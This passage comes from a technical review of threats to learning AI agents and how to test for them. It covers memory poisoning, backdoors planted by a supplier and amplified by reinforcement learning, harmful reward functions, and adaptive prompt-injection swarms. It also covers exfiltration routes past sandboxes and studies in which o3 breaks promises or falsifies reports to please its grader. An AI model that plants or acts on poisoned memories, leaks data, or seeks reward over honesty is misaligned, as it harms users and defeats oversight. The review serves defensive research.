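The way an agent loads its memory also affects whether a planted memory influences later sessions. Dash and colleagues planted false accounts of past successes in two agents running the same model. OpenClaw, which loads saved memory only when the model runs a search, stored 32% of them, and 12% of the stored accounts influenced a later session. Hermes, which adds its saved memory to the system prompt at the start of every session, stored 73%, and 35% of those influenced a later session. Multiplying the two rates for each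 agent gives the share of all planted accounts that influenced a later session, about 4% for OpenClaw and 26% for Hermes.

### What do defences cost?

Filters designed for prompt injection miss many poisoned records, because a false fact need not contain an instruction. The best filter that Dash and colleagues tested caught 68% of attacks overall but only 42.5% of those without obvious warning signs. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. At those rates, if one text in a thousand is malicious, the filter would reject about 15 harmless texts for every attack it caught.

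Torres and colleagues built a defence that scores each candidate record before storing it. At the middle of its three strictness levels, a language model rates four properties from 0 to 1: usefulness (u), reliability (r), resemblance to an instruction (t), and how identifiable and trusted the origin is (o). The software stores the record if 0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6. A plain fact has t = 0, so it passes the second test whatever its source. A false email address from an untrusted sender, with t = 0.1 and o = 0.2, also passes that test because t(1 − o) is only 0.08. If the address seems essential (u = 1), the record passes the first test even with r = 0. This gap may help explain why at least 70% of attacks still entered memory with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini.

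The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist and a second judge. It cut storage of malicious records to 15% on average for three of the four models, but a small Llama model still stored 77%. Adding a check at retrieval reduced completed attacks to below 12% for the first three models and to 20% for Llama. In the one memory system the paper examines in detail, the defence made ordinary answers only slightly worse. The attackers did not know about the defence, so these rates would probably be higher against attackers who did.

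Sunil and colleagues' trust scores were too strict with one model and too lenient with another. With GPT-4o-mini, their defence rejected all 23 candidate records, including good ones, which prevented poisoning but left the agent with no memory to use. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it stored 82 records, all with a perfect score, and 54 of them were poisoned.

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose software adds a memory file to every session's system prompt. Labelling the file as untrusted made three models less likely to store malicious entries, but it rarely stopped them acting on entries already there. The label covered the whole file, so it could not separate good entries from bad. When models were instead told that they could delete suspicious entries, they never did.

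Recording each entry's source is more useful if ordinary software enforces a rule based on that source. For example, the accounting agent could treat a lesson from a README as a hint, while its software blocks any download based on that lesson alone. But a lesson often combines several sources. If it inherits the trust level of the least trusted one, nearly every lesson from a coding task will count as untrusted, because nearly every such task involves reading other people's code.

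**Expiry.** Chen and colleagues describe a payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the account details without the date, then pays an invoice to the obsolete account on 13 July. Storing the expiry date in a separate field that software checks would prevent this. General rules about age are less reliable. Copilot deletes facts that go unused for 28 days, so it would keep a poisoned fact that agents retrieve every week. Sunil and colleagues' defence lowers trust as records age, so at first it penalises older genuine records more than a newly planted one.

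*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which an agent disclosed one user's entries to another because it searched a common pool. Dividing the store by user, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval each prevented the disclosure. But complete separation also prevents one user's agent from learning from another's work. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes sharing reusable experience while keeping personal preferences separate. This would protect a user's private settings, but the date-helper lesson looks like reusable experience, so it would still spread.

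### What must a test across sessions measure?

A test that resets memory before each task starts every session with the same clean Mₜ₋₁. Nothing stored earlier can reach a later context, so the test cannot detect delayed harm, however vulnerable the agent is. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions, though several have appeared since.

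Single-session tests can miss attacks that act later through memory. When Yang and colleagues tuned attack texts to work through memory, the attack on a system called Graphiti succeeded in only 4.3% of the sessions in which the agent first read the text, but it changed at least one later action in 30.1% of runs. The second figure covers several chances for the attack to succeed, as real use would. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) likewise found that agents with low attack rates in single interactions remained vulnerable to delayed attacks, especially through reusable skills.

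A test for the accounting agent should start with genuine records, plant one false line, and continue with ordinary tasks from several users. It needs four measurements:

| Measure | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|
| Delay | Number of sessions from the write to the first harmful action |
| Persistence | Share of later sessions in which the agent still retrieves the false content, and the share in which it acts on it |
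| Spread | New records that repeat the false content, and the other users and projects they affect |
| Recovery | Whether a repair removes the original and its copies while keeping the genuine records |

How long an attack persists depends heavily on what happens between writing the corrupted memory and reading it. Xu and colleagues found no steady decline over five follow-up sessions, but they gave a fresh agent the same stored files and much the same prompt each time. Yang and colleagues used varied tasks and let memory keep changing. For four of the five systems they tested, the attack affected a smaller share of tasks after more than 30 sessions than in the first ten. The evaluator should therefore vary the later tasks, including some unrelated to the false record.

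Chen and colleagues asked agents to repair their poisoned memory and found that 86.3% of attempts removed or neutralised the false content, 62.5% kept all the required genuine records, and only 56.1% did both. The agent software mattered as much as the memory system. With the same memory system and model, 87.6% of repairs succeeded in OpenClaw and 21.2% in Hermes. These rates may overstate recovery in longer runs, because each repair started from the memory as it stood just after the attack, before any later task could have copied the false content. For the accounting agent, the evaluator should therefore attempt the repair both before and after the second date-helper lesson exists.

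The evaluator should also run each sequence of tasks without the planted line, as a baseline. Sessions within one sequence share a memory, so their outcomes are not independent. Twenty sequences of 50 sessions provide 20 independent results, not 1,000.

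## What new threats arise because the loop learns?

A habit trained into the model's weights is harder to remove than a false lesson stored in memory. Testing the parts separately can also miss the habit, because it may not exist until the parts have trained together.

### How one success becomes a habit

When an update compares several attempts at the same task, each attempt gets a weight called its advantage. Huang and colleagues write the advantage of attempt i as

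Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r is the list of rewards in the group and std(r) is their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes an output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the accounting agent attempts the export repair four times. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| What the attempt did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the date filter, but wrongly | 0 | −0.58 |
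| Edited the wrong file | 0 | −0.58 |
| Ran out of steps | 0 | −0.58 |
| Sent the problem to an outside server and copied the answer | 1 | +1.73 |

The update makes the entire fourth output more likely, including the request to the server, because the formula doesn't distinguish what caused the pass from whatever else the output contained. Over many groups, accidental details tend to cancel out because they occur in failures as often as in passes. But a detail that regularly accompanies success is reinforced, whether or not the operator wanted it.

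*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. The prediction combines how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with how much the reward favours it. The simplest equation of this kind is the one biologists use for a gene with a constant advantage. If p is the share of outputs that show the behaviour, each update changes it by about

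Δp = s · p(1 − p),

where s grows with the learning rate and with the behaviour's average advantage. With s = 0.05, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% reaches only 1.2% after 50 updates. It then passes 50% at about update 138 and 90% at about update 182. The pressure is the same throughout, but an evaluator who stopped looking at update 50 would have seen almost nothing.

The Beam developers tested a related equation for the growth of the reward itself against 318 training runs. They fitted its one constant on a single run, and its predictions then had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. They also found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning was informative about its behaviour afterwards, although the rates could change dramatically.

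### A planted habit that clean training strengthened

The supplier that Lai and colleagues study exploits this process. The planted examples teach a model to send questions to the supplier's server. The server returns correct answers, so responses that use it score better than the model's own attempts, even though the reinforcement-learning data and reward are clean. Auditors would find no fault in the verifier, because the answers it rewards are correct.

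Lai and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and on Claude Haiku 4.5. Before reinforcement learning, the models consulted the server in 0 to 0.2% of responses. Afterwards, they consulted it in 40 to 98% of responses to training inputs and 13 to 30% of responses to held-out inputs. In one run with Qwen3-8B, the recorded rate stayed at zero for 144 updates, then reached nearly 100% by update 300. The advantage of responses that consulted the server rose before the rate did, so someone monitoring that advantage could have noticed the problem earlier.

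In the same run, however, accuracy on held-out questions rose from about 10% to about 30%, so an operator who watched only the score would have thought the model was improving. The server's answer key included those questions, so the model could have gained much of this by looking up answers. By forwarding questions to the server, the model also leaks them, including the operator's training tasks and, after release, customers' requests.

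The server could influence responses that never contacted it. In one experiment, it added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its answers. Qwen3-8B copied the recommendation into its own responses, and training reinforced each response as a whole. On 103 held-out 3D-printer questions, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%. When the server instead supplied code with a security flaw, the share of insecure code on held-out prompts rose from 6% to 72%, compared with 2% for a model without the planted habit. If this happened to the accounting agent, blocking the server after training would stop the leak but leave the insecure coding style in the weights.

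Further training on the same tasks might not remove the habit either. Once nearly every attempt passes by consulting the server, the rewards are equal, so the update does not favor an honest solution.

### Where the attack failed, and what it needs

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the brand recommendation, which it described as an apparent attempt to make the model advertise a product. It still forwarded questions to the server. Its safety training protected it against text that looked suspicious, but a request for help with a question looked like ordinary tool use.

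The attack also failed on Qwen3-8B when the supplier planted a weaker habit, which the same 600 updates did not amplify. It is unclear how much poisoned data the attack needs, because Lai and colleagues call the 2% used in this failed case a "lower poison rate" but also write that poisoned examples made up less than 1% of the data.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests a reason for such failures. Its models learned a game where a key usually works but a hammer is sometimes better. When 1 in 23 decisions in their earlier training text switched to the hammer, the models learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with small groups. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the preference for the key and did more harm than good. A planted habit may also die out if training samples too few successes early on. But rarity in the log is weak evidence of safety,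 because in one run the probability of switching under a particular rule rose by 93 percentage points even though the model never tried the hammer under that rule during training.

Several assumptions make the attack easier in the laboratory than elsewhere. The training sandbox must allow outbound network access, the earlier and later training tasks must overlap, and the later tasks must come from public datasets. Lai and colleagues also gave their server the answer to every training and evaluation question. Nobody outside the company would have such answers for the accounting program's private code. A stronger model behind the server might supply them, but a supplier attacking one of the best available models might not have a stronger one.

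Network rules are therefore a direct defence. If the sandbox blocks unlisted addresses, a request to the server returns nothing and earns no extra reward. The operator would then have to keep local copies of the libraries that the agent legitimately downloads.

Reading transcripts for general signs of harm worked badly. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a content filter, on 409 training responses from Haiku. It flagged 13, none of which were requests to the server. A language-model auditor flagged 22 responses, one of them correctly. These results don't show that the requests were hard to find, and Lai and colleagues expect that a reviewer looking for unusual tool calls would probably notice them. Checking a list of contacted addresses would be simpler, and a firewall's record of this kind first exposed the ROME agent's behaviour.

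More thorough testing before training is of limited help, because it can still miss behavior that is rare but will occur many times during training. If 500 test responses contain no request to an outside server, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the test has about a 5% chance of showing such a request at all, while the accounting agent's training run of 256,000 attempts would sample one about 26 times.

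### When the customer supplies the reward

A customer of a rented training service controls the reward completely, unlike the supplier in the backdoor study, who never touches it. Huang and colleagues tested a harmful reward on one such service, Tinker, by supplying harmful requests and a reward model that gave higher scores to more harmful answers. They estimated that such an attack could cost as little as $20.

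A judge model's harmfulness score for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rose after the training from 0.25 to 79.20 on the HarmBench test and from 0.17 to 67.69 on AdvBench. The trained model also helped with a type of software attack that Huang and colleagues did not find in the training requests. The reward model had scored only final answers, but the reasoning before them also changed, from planning a refusal to planning to comply. The advantage formula would produce this change if the update covered the reasoning as well as the answer, as is usual, though Huang and colleagues found it surprising.

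Their defence, called Bait, tests the customer's reward function during training:

1. The provider replaces some of the model's responses with openly harmful ones from another model. In the main experiments this was 6 responses out of 24.
2. The customer's code scores the whole group without knowing which responses the provider planted.
3. If the planted responses score at least as well on average as the model's own, the provider reverses the sign of the rewards in that group before the update.

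Tinker's customers can't change how the provider runs the updates, so Huang and colleagues tested the defence on their own system with smaller models. One in five tasks was harmful, and the rest came from an ordinary environment. With EZPoints, a puzzle environment, the defence cut the final harmfulness score from 28.6 to 6.8, about where the model had started. With WebShop, a simulated online shop, it cut the score from 61.1 to 22.0, though results varied widely between runs. Accuracy on the ordinary tasks changed little. Training took 3.8% longer and needed 46.7% more memory.

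The defence flagged up to 75% of harmless groups at the start of training. This did little damage because the untrained model usually failed every attempt in those groups, so the rewards were all zero and reversing them had no effect.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and gives zero to the responses that look most harmful. This raised the share of harmful groups that the provider missed from about 5% to 30%. It did not make the final model more harmful when the provider planted six responses, partly because the attacker also gave zero to some of the harmful responses the model itself had produced. With only one planted response, the harmfulness score rose from 6.1 to 13.7. This was one adaptive attack, and a customer who was better at recognising the planted responses might do more damage.

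Bait is also limited to detecting a preference for harm that the provider has anticipated, so it does not protect a customer from bad rewards in general. Suppose a customer's reward function accidentally gives the accounting agent a high score for disabling slow tests. The planted responses would score badly, so the defence would find nothing, and the agent would learn to disable tests. The provider also has to train and store a model that answers harmful requests, and a thief could misuse that model.

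### Learning to follow the grader

A policy may learn a more general strategy than a single bad habit: working out what scores well with its grader (the verifier during training, or a later evaluation or monitor) and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking. The boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. A model that avoids cheating only because it expects the grader to detect it is seeking reward without hacking it, even though its behaviour looks good.

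Observation alone can't identify such a model while the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore used invented documents, such as memos and news articles, to change the model's beliefs about both. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each, one on each of two sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task.

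| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents made both early copies more honest than the unmodified model, probably because they mention honesty so often. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

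Højmark and colleagues also used harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, to test whether the model sided with the grader, users, leadership or an invented European law when two of them disagreed. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader in every pairing that included it. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that later versions were more easily influenced by documents.

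The rise was clear in only two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two. All the saved versions came from one training run, so they can't show how often such a trend occurs. When Højmark and colleagues validated the method on models trained to please a known party, the method usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that model.

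vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. A single course project on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking in every model.

Training that rewards cheating may make reward-seeking stronger. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. The corresponding figures for Kimi K2.5 were 15 and 2. An exploitable verifier in the accounting agent's training could therefore make the agent more reward-seeking as well as teach it a particular exploit.

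### What theory predicts

These experiments measured which behaviours spread in particular runs. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why they spread. The framework breaks the change in a trait's frequency into the separate training pressures behind it, and the paper reports that it held up in tests on several training pipelines. It also predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in a toy model from *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare.

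The equation for Δp shows why the variety of training tasks could matter. Suppose training lasts 500 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, and s is again 0.05. A shortcut that works on one kind of task gets only five useful updates, which raise its share on that task from 1% to about 1.3%. Reward-seeking works on every kind of task, so it gets all 500 updates, which raise its share from one in a million to nearly 100%. If there were only one kind of task, the shortcut would become common first, and once every attempt passed, reward-seeking would have no advantage left.

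This arithmetic assumes that both behaviours score equally well and that shortcuts never carry over between tasks. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. The o3 experiment doesn't test the prediction, because it compared earlier and later versions of one run instead of runs with more and less variety.

The same process can spread good behaviour. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for beneficial traits, improved results on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure, which is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning mainly does damage. However, Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeking model would also score well on alignment benchmarks if it expected the grader to favour good behaviour. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator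 would have to change the model's beliefs about grading and see whether the good behaviour remained.

### How long does a test result last?

A clean test of every part before training doesn't establish that the trained loop is safe. The timing field of a threat model therefore has to give the last point at which the adversary may act and the version of the weights that the result covers. It also needs retest conditions, which list the changes that end the result's validity. For the accounting agent, these could be:

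| Change | Why the earlier result may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The policy trains for a set number of further updates | A rare habit may have become common | The whole loop with the new weights |
| The training sandbox gains a tool or network address | A dormant habit may begin to earn rewards | Tool calls during training, and the trained policy |
| Someone changes the reward or the verifier | Different behaviours now gain an advantage | Refusal of harmful requests as well as the rewarded task |
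| A supplier provides new starting weights or data | They may contain a different planted habit | The model before and after reinforcement learning |
| The operator removes a monitor | A policy that follows its grader may behave differently | The same tasks with and without signs of monitoring |

An operator can calculate how many updates to allow between tests. If 500 responses show no sign of a habit, its rate may still be 0.6%. With s = 0.05, it would reach 5% after about 43 updates, so an operator who wants to catch it before then must test at least every 43 updates. Running the full test that often may be impractical, but software can check each batch for calls to new addresses and compare the average advantage of the responses that make them with that of the other responses.

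Such a check covers only behaviours that someone has thought to count. Network calls and edits to test files are easy to count, but reward-seeking is much harder. Højmark and colleagues had to train 36 modified copies of each saved version of o3 to measure it in coding style alone.

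## How does a threat model become a repeatable safety test?

A threat model for the whole loop needs a row for each part, because an outsider who edits a README and a supplier who plants a behavior in a component have different access and act at different times. A tester can then turn each row into a repeatable experiment. The results will depend heavily on how strong the simulated attacker is and how the tester counts attempts.

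### The completed threat model

The table completes the six fields for the accounting agent, with illustrative numbers.

| Row | Failure condition | Adversary | Access | Timing | Budget | Trusted parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The agent runs a program from an unlisted address, or takes over three times its usual steps | Outsider who maintains one library | Writes the README; reads public information | Before the episode | 20 texts of up to 500 words, 10 episodes each | Verifier, simulator, memory, weights |
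| Verifier | A repair passes although some month's export is wrong | The policy itself | Writes files that the verifier reads; can't read the hidden tests | During the episode | 256,000 training attempts | Planner, simulator, memory, sandbox |
| Simulator | It approves a command that deletes or exposes customer records | Someone who can edit its training logs | Rewrites recorded results | Before the simulator's update | 500 of 5,000 records | Planner, verifier, memory, policy weights |
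| Memory | The agent acts on a false lesson in a later task | The same outsider | Writes the README; can't write to memory directly | First session; the tester watches 30 more | One text per sequence | Verifier, simulator, weights, memory software but not its contents |
| Update | After training, the agent contacts an unlisted server in ordinary tasks | Supplier of the starting weights | Adds earlier training examples; runs a server | Before reinforcement learning | 2% of those examples | Verifier, reward, later training data |

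The last column also shows which combinations remain uncovered. For example, the planner row treats the weights as trusted, so it doesn't cover a README written to exploit a behavior that the supplier planted in them.

### From rows to tests

The test uses each failure condition from the threat model unchanged. The tester also has to decide what to alter, what to hold fixed, and how to measure whether the agent still does its job.

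| Row | What the tester alters | What stays fixed | Metric | Score on honest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The README | Tool results, empty memory, weights | Share of episodes with a forbidden download; attacked steps divided by normal steps | Faults repaired with the original README |
| Verifier | The submitted files | Tasks, tests, sandbox | Share of attempts, and of tasks, that pass with a wrong export | Share of known good repairs that pass |
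| Simulator | 500 log entries | Other logs, training settings, planner | Share of dangerous commands chosen by the planner that the simulator approves | Share of safe commands it approves |
| Memory | One README in the first session | Genuine records and the order of later tasks | Share of sequences with a harmful action | Tasks completed in the same sequences without the text |
| Update | Starting weights, with or without the planted examples | Tasks, reward, network rules | Rate of calls to unlisted servers before and after training | Faults repaired by each model with the server unavailable |

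Running a test with and without the attack makes the attack's effect easier to isolate. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives a model either a normal document or one with an added instruction to output a random string. A program then checks whether the string appears in the answer. The model would almost never produce a long random string by chance, so the test needs no judge. The adversary can change the document but not the agent's permissions, the model's parameters or the evaluator.

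The honest score shows when an agent looks safe because it does nothing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also measures how often the agent asks the user for approval. Without that measure, an agent that asked before every command could score well on both safety and task completion.

Holding tool results fixed removes noise unrelated to the attack. Xu and colleagues used simulated tools in their study of agents that fail to stop, because real web pages move, change and limit requests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise resetting the agent's state between trials. In the memory row, each trial is a whole sequence of sessions, so the reset comes between sequences.

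The verifier test can't use the full budget in its row, because making 256,000 attempts would amount to repeating the training run. A tester can partly compensate by using a few hundred attempts from a capable attacker that can read the verifier's code. The tester should record that the test substituted knowledge of the code for attempts, because nobody has shown how much knowledge makes up for a given number of missing attempts.

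### Why test both the parts and the whole loop?

Suppose one test confirms that memory labels every lesson taken from a README "untrusted", and another confirms that the planner ignores downloads suggested by text with that label. If the harness removes labels to save space when it assembles the planner's context, both tests pass, but the complete agent still installs the malicious helper. Dehghantanha and Homayoun report that end-to-end scenarios often reveal such integration faults, which narrower attack tests miss.

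A whole-loop test can miss a fault that the current policy doesn't exploit. Suppose the verifier passes any repair that makes the export return an empty file. If the policy always attempts an honest repair, the whole-loop test will show no undeserved passes. Testing the verifier alone with deliberately bad repairs would expose the fault before further training could reinforce its use.

### How strong should the attacker be?

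*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) varies the attacker while keeping the target and the tasks the same. In each of its 100 scenarios, the attacker controls part of one tool result and succeeds only if the model calls an unrelated tool with exactly specified values, such as logging a blood pressure reading when the user wanted to book a tutor. Most of these calls are harmless, so the test measures whether a model follows an attacker's instructions separately from whether it recognises harmful ones.

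The attacker is 16 copies of a model in eight teams, which share notes and rankings of their best attempts. The table shows the percentage of scenarios that the attacker broke. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the target models, so the percentages do not apply to Google's products.

| Attacking model | Limit on queries per scenario | Gemini 3.8 Flash as target | Gemini 4 Argon as target |
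|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, able to read the target's reasoning | 150 | 39% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 66% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 90% | 34% |

A tester who used only the first two attackers in the table would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack. Seeing the target's reasoning, using a stronger attacking model and allowing more queries each uncovered failures. The success rate against Argon had reached 34% and was still rising when the budget ran out, so a more persistent attacker may do much better.

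An attacker's success rate can also depend on whether it may learn from one scenario to the next. Argon broke 65% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries when Kurakin and colleagues started it with no stored strategies, and 95% when it could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios. A budget should therefore specify what the attacker may carry over, as well as how many queries it gets.

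A fixed list of attacks does not test a defence against an attacker that adapts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Some defences that stopped most fixed attacks had attack success rates of up to 50.0% once the attacker could revise its text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reported an even larger gap in a comparison where human attackers succeeded in every scenario and the fixed attack in none. Fixed attacks are still useful for checking that an old fault has not returned.

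Zeng and colleagues compared repeated rounds of attack and repair with a single repair based on up to 15 stored attacks. Both methods used the same checks to protect honest solutions. Claude Opus 5, which could read the verifier's code, then succeeded in 83.3% of its attacks after the single repair and 63.1% after the repeated repairs.

An adaptive attack can also fail because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* describes trying an automated attacker that couldn't improve its texts because it got no signal about which ones were better. The paper rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness. A tester can check for this problem by running the same attacker against a model known to be vulnerable.

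Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to weigh the result. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack succeeds against a model with an unacceptable weakness, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the attack fails, the odds that the model has the weakness are multiplied by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed attack cuts the odds by a factor of nine. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the attack usually succeeds even against an acceptable model, and a failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Estimating q₀ is difficult because the tester needs a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

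### Success per attempt and success per task

In the verifier study, Opus 5 attacked 102 repaired tasks three times each, without any help, and succeeded in 12.1% of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the share of tasks broken at least once would be

1 − (1 − 0.121)³ = 32.1%.

At least one attempt succeeded on 18 of the 102 tasks (17.6%). About 37 of the 306 attempts succeeded overall, or roughly two in three of those made on the 18 broken tasks. Because the successes were concentrated in a few weak verifiers, repairing those would help more than slightly improving all 102.

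This concentration also makes the estimate less certain. It can be measured by a correlation ρ, which is 0 if attempts at the same task are unrelated and 1 if they always end the same way. Fitting a standard beta-binomial model to the two rates gives a ρ of about 0.67. With m attempts per task, Kaur's approximation divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so the 306 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones. The 95% margin of error grows from about 3.7 to 5.6 percentage points. Testing new tasks would narrow this margin faster than repeating the old ones.

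A few attempts also give little evidence about any single task. Across three benchmarks, Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks before the repairs. After the repairs, all three unaided attempts failed on 201 of them. But an attack that works 63% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing three times in a row.

Published studies sometimes compare success rates that measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a study that reported 89% success for its own method of defeating safety training and 31% for a rival. The study collected 392 responses per request for its own method and counted a success if the best-scoring one worked, but it collected only one response per request for the rival. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. To show the effect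 of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and the model complied at least once with 83% of the requests.

### What does a clean result prove?

If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate p could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that would produce such a clean run 5% of the time:

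(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For the planner row's 200 episodes, the bound is 1.5%.

However, those episodes use only 20 different texts. If the ten episodes with the same text always ended the same way, the test would contain 20 independent trials, and the bound would be about 14%. The correct bound probably lies between that figure and the one for fully independent episodes, so the tester should report the number of texts as well as the number of episodes.

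An adaptive attacker who sends 100 messages, each based on the last response, has carried out one campaign, which Kaur counts as one trial. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on a system whose ordinary software checked each answer before the user saw it. Dividing 3 by 15,000 gives an upper bound of 0.02%, but the attacker developed its methods over hundreds of rounds, so the attacks were not independent. If they had come from ten separate campaigns, the bound would be 26%. For a filter written in ordinary code, inspecting the code may give better evidence than either bound.

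The update row has the same problem, but addressing it takes more compute. If a tester trains one model and samples 500 responses from it, the responses are evidence about that model but provide only one observation of what the training process might produce.

Each bound also applies only to the attacker used in the test. When the two Flash models in the table couldn't read Argon's reasoning, neither broke any of the 100 scenarios against it, which gives each an upper bound of about 3% under that condition. Argon itself, as the attacker with the same number of queries, broke 13%.

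### MATRA: starting from what could be damaged

Tests like these take time, so an operator has to decide which to run first. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, present a method that starts from the assets in a particular deployment and works backwards:

1. The analyst draws a diagram of how data move through the system and lists the assets, such as passwords and databases.
2. The system's owner rates how much harm would follow if each asset leaked, changed or became unavailable.
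3. For each serious harm, the analyst builds an attack tree. The harm is at the root, the objectives an attacker must achieve are below it, and the branches end in concrete routes, such as a support email with hidden instructions.
4. The analyst rates each route's likelihood as low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's skill and the existing controls. Each objective takes its highest-rated route, because the attacker can choose the easiest. The whole scenario takes its lowest-rated objective, because all of them must succeed.
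5. A fixed table combines likelihood and harm into a risk score from 1 to 9.

In the case study, a developer runs a booking website and uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to answer customers' emails and query the live database. The analysis identifies seven assets and nine harmful scenarios. The table shows the three scenarios scored in detail.

| Scenario | Score by default | Added controls | New score |
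|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's email makes the agent send out other customers' records | 9 | Sandbox with no network access | 9 |
| The same | 9 | The sandbox, a list of permitted email recipients, and removal of data hidden in links | 3 |
| A competitor's web page makes the agent overload the database | 9 | Limits on query time, cost and connections | 3 |
| The agent corrupts booking records by mistake | 6 | Read-only access to the database | 3 |

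The sandbox alone doesn't lower the first score because the agent's messaging tool runs outside it. The agent can still email the records, or put them in the address of an image that the developer's chat program loads automatically. A test that checked only whether the sandbox blocked network traffic from inside it would have passed.

The last scenario involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings over 90 days old, and the agent writes a command that cancels the paid ones too. Read-only access prevents this, but it also prevents the agent from cancelling the unpaid ones. The scores don't count that failure, so a test also needs to score how well the agent completes legitimate tasks.

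The scores are coarse in other ways. A scenario with high impact can't score below 3, so 3 can mean "unlikely" or "impossible". The owner rated accidental corruption of the database as moderate harm, but the scenario received the high rating because MATRA uses the worst rating across all sources. With the moderate rating, the score would have been 4 by default and 2 with read-only access. Scoring only the easiest route can also understate risk. If an attacker has five independent routes that each work 20% of the time, at least one will work 67% of the time. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend looking at all routes as well as the easiest.

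The formal game in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* is more precise than MATRA. It fixes the adversary's moves and the winning condition, so two testers can measure the same quantity. But it doesn't show which failures would matter most to a booking business, or that the messaging tool runs outside the sandbox. An analyst using MATRA learns such things from a diagram and a conversation with the owner. MATRA's likelihoods are expert judgements, though, so a second analyst might rate them differently.

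The two approaches work best in sequence. An operator can use MATRA to choose the rows, then replace the most influential likelihood ratings with measured rates. The operator should decide in advance which rates count as low, moderate and high, to avoid adjusting the categories to fit the results. For a modular loop, the operator would also have to add the update row, because none of the nine scenarios in the case study involves training.

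### What should the record contain?

Another tester should be able to repeat the experiment from its record. This example covers the planner test, with invented results.

| Entry | Example for the accounting agent |
|---|---|
| System version | Weights, prompts, harness, tools, network rules and starting memory, each with a version number; random seeds |
| Threat model | All six fields of the planner row |
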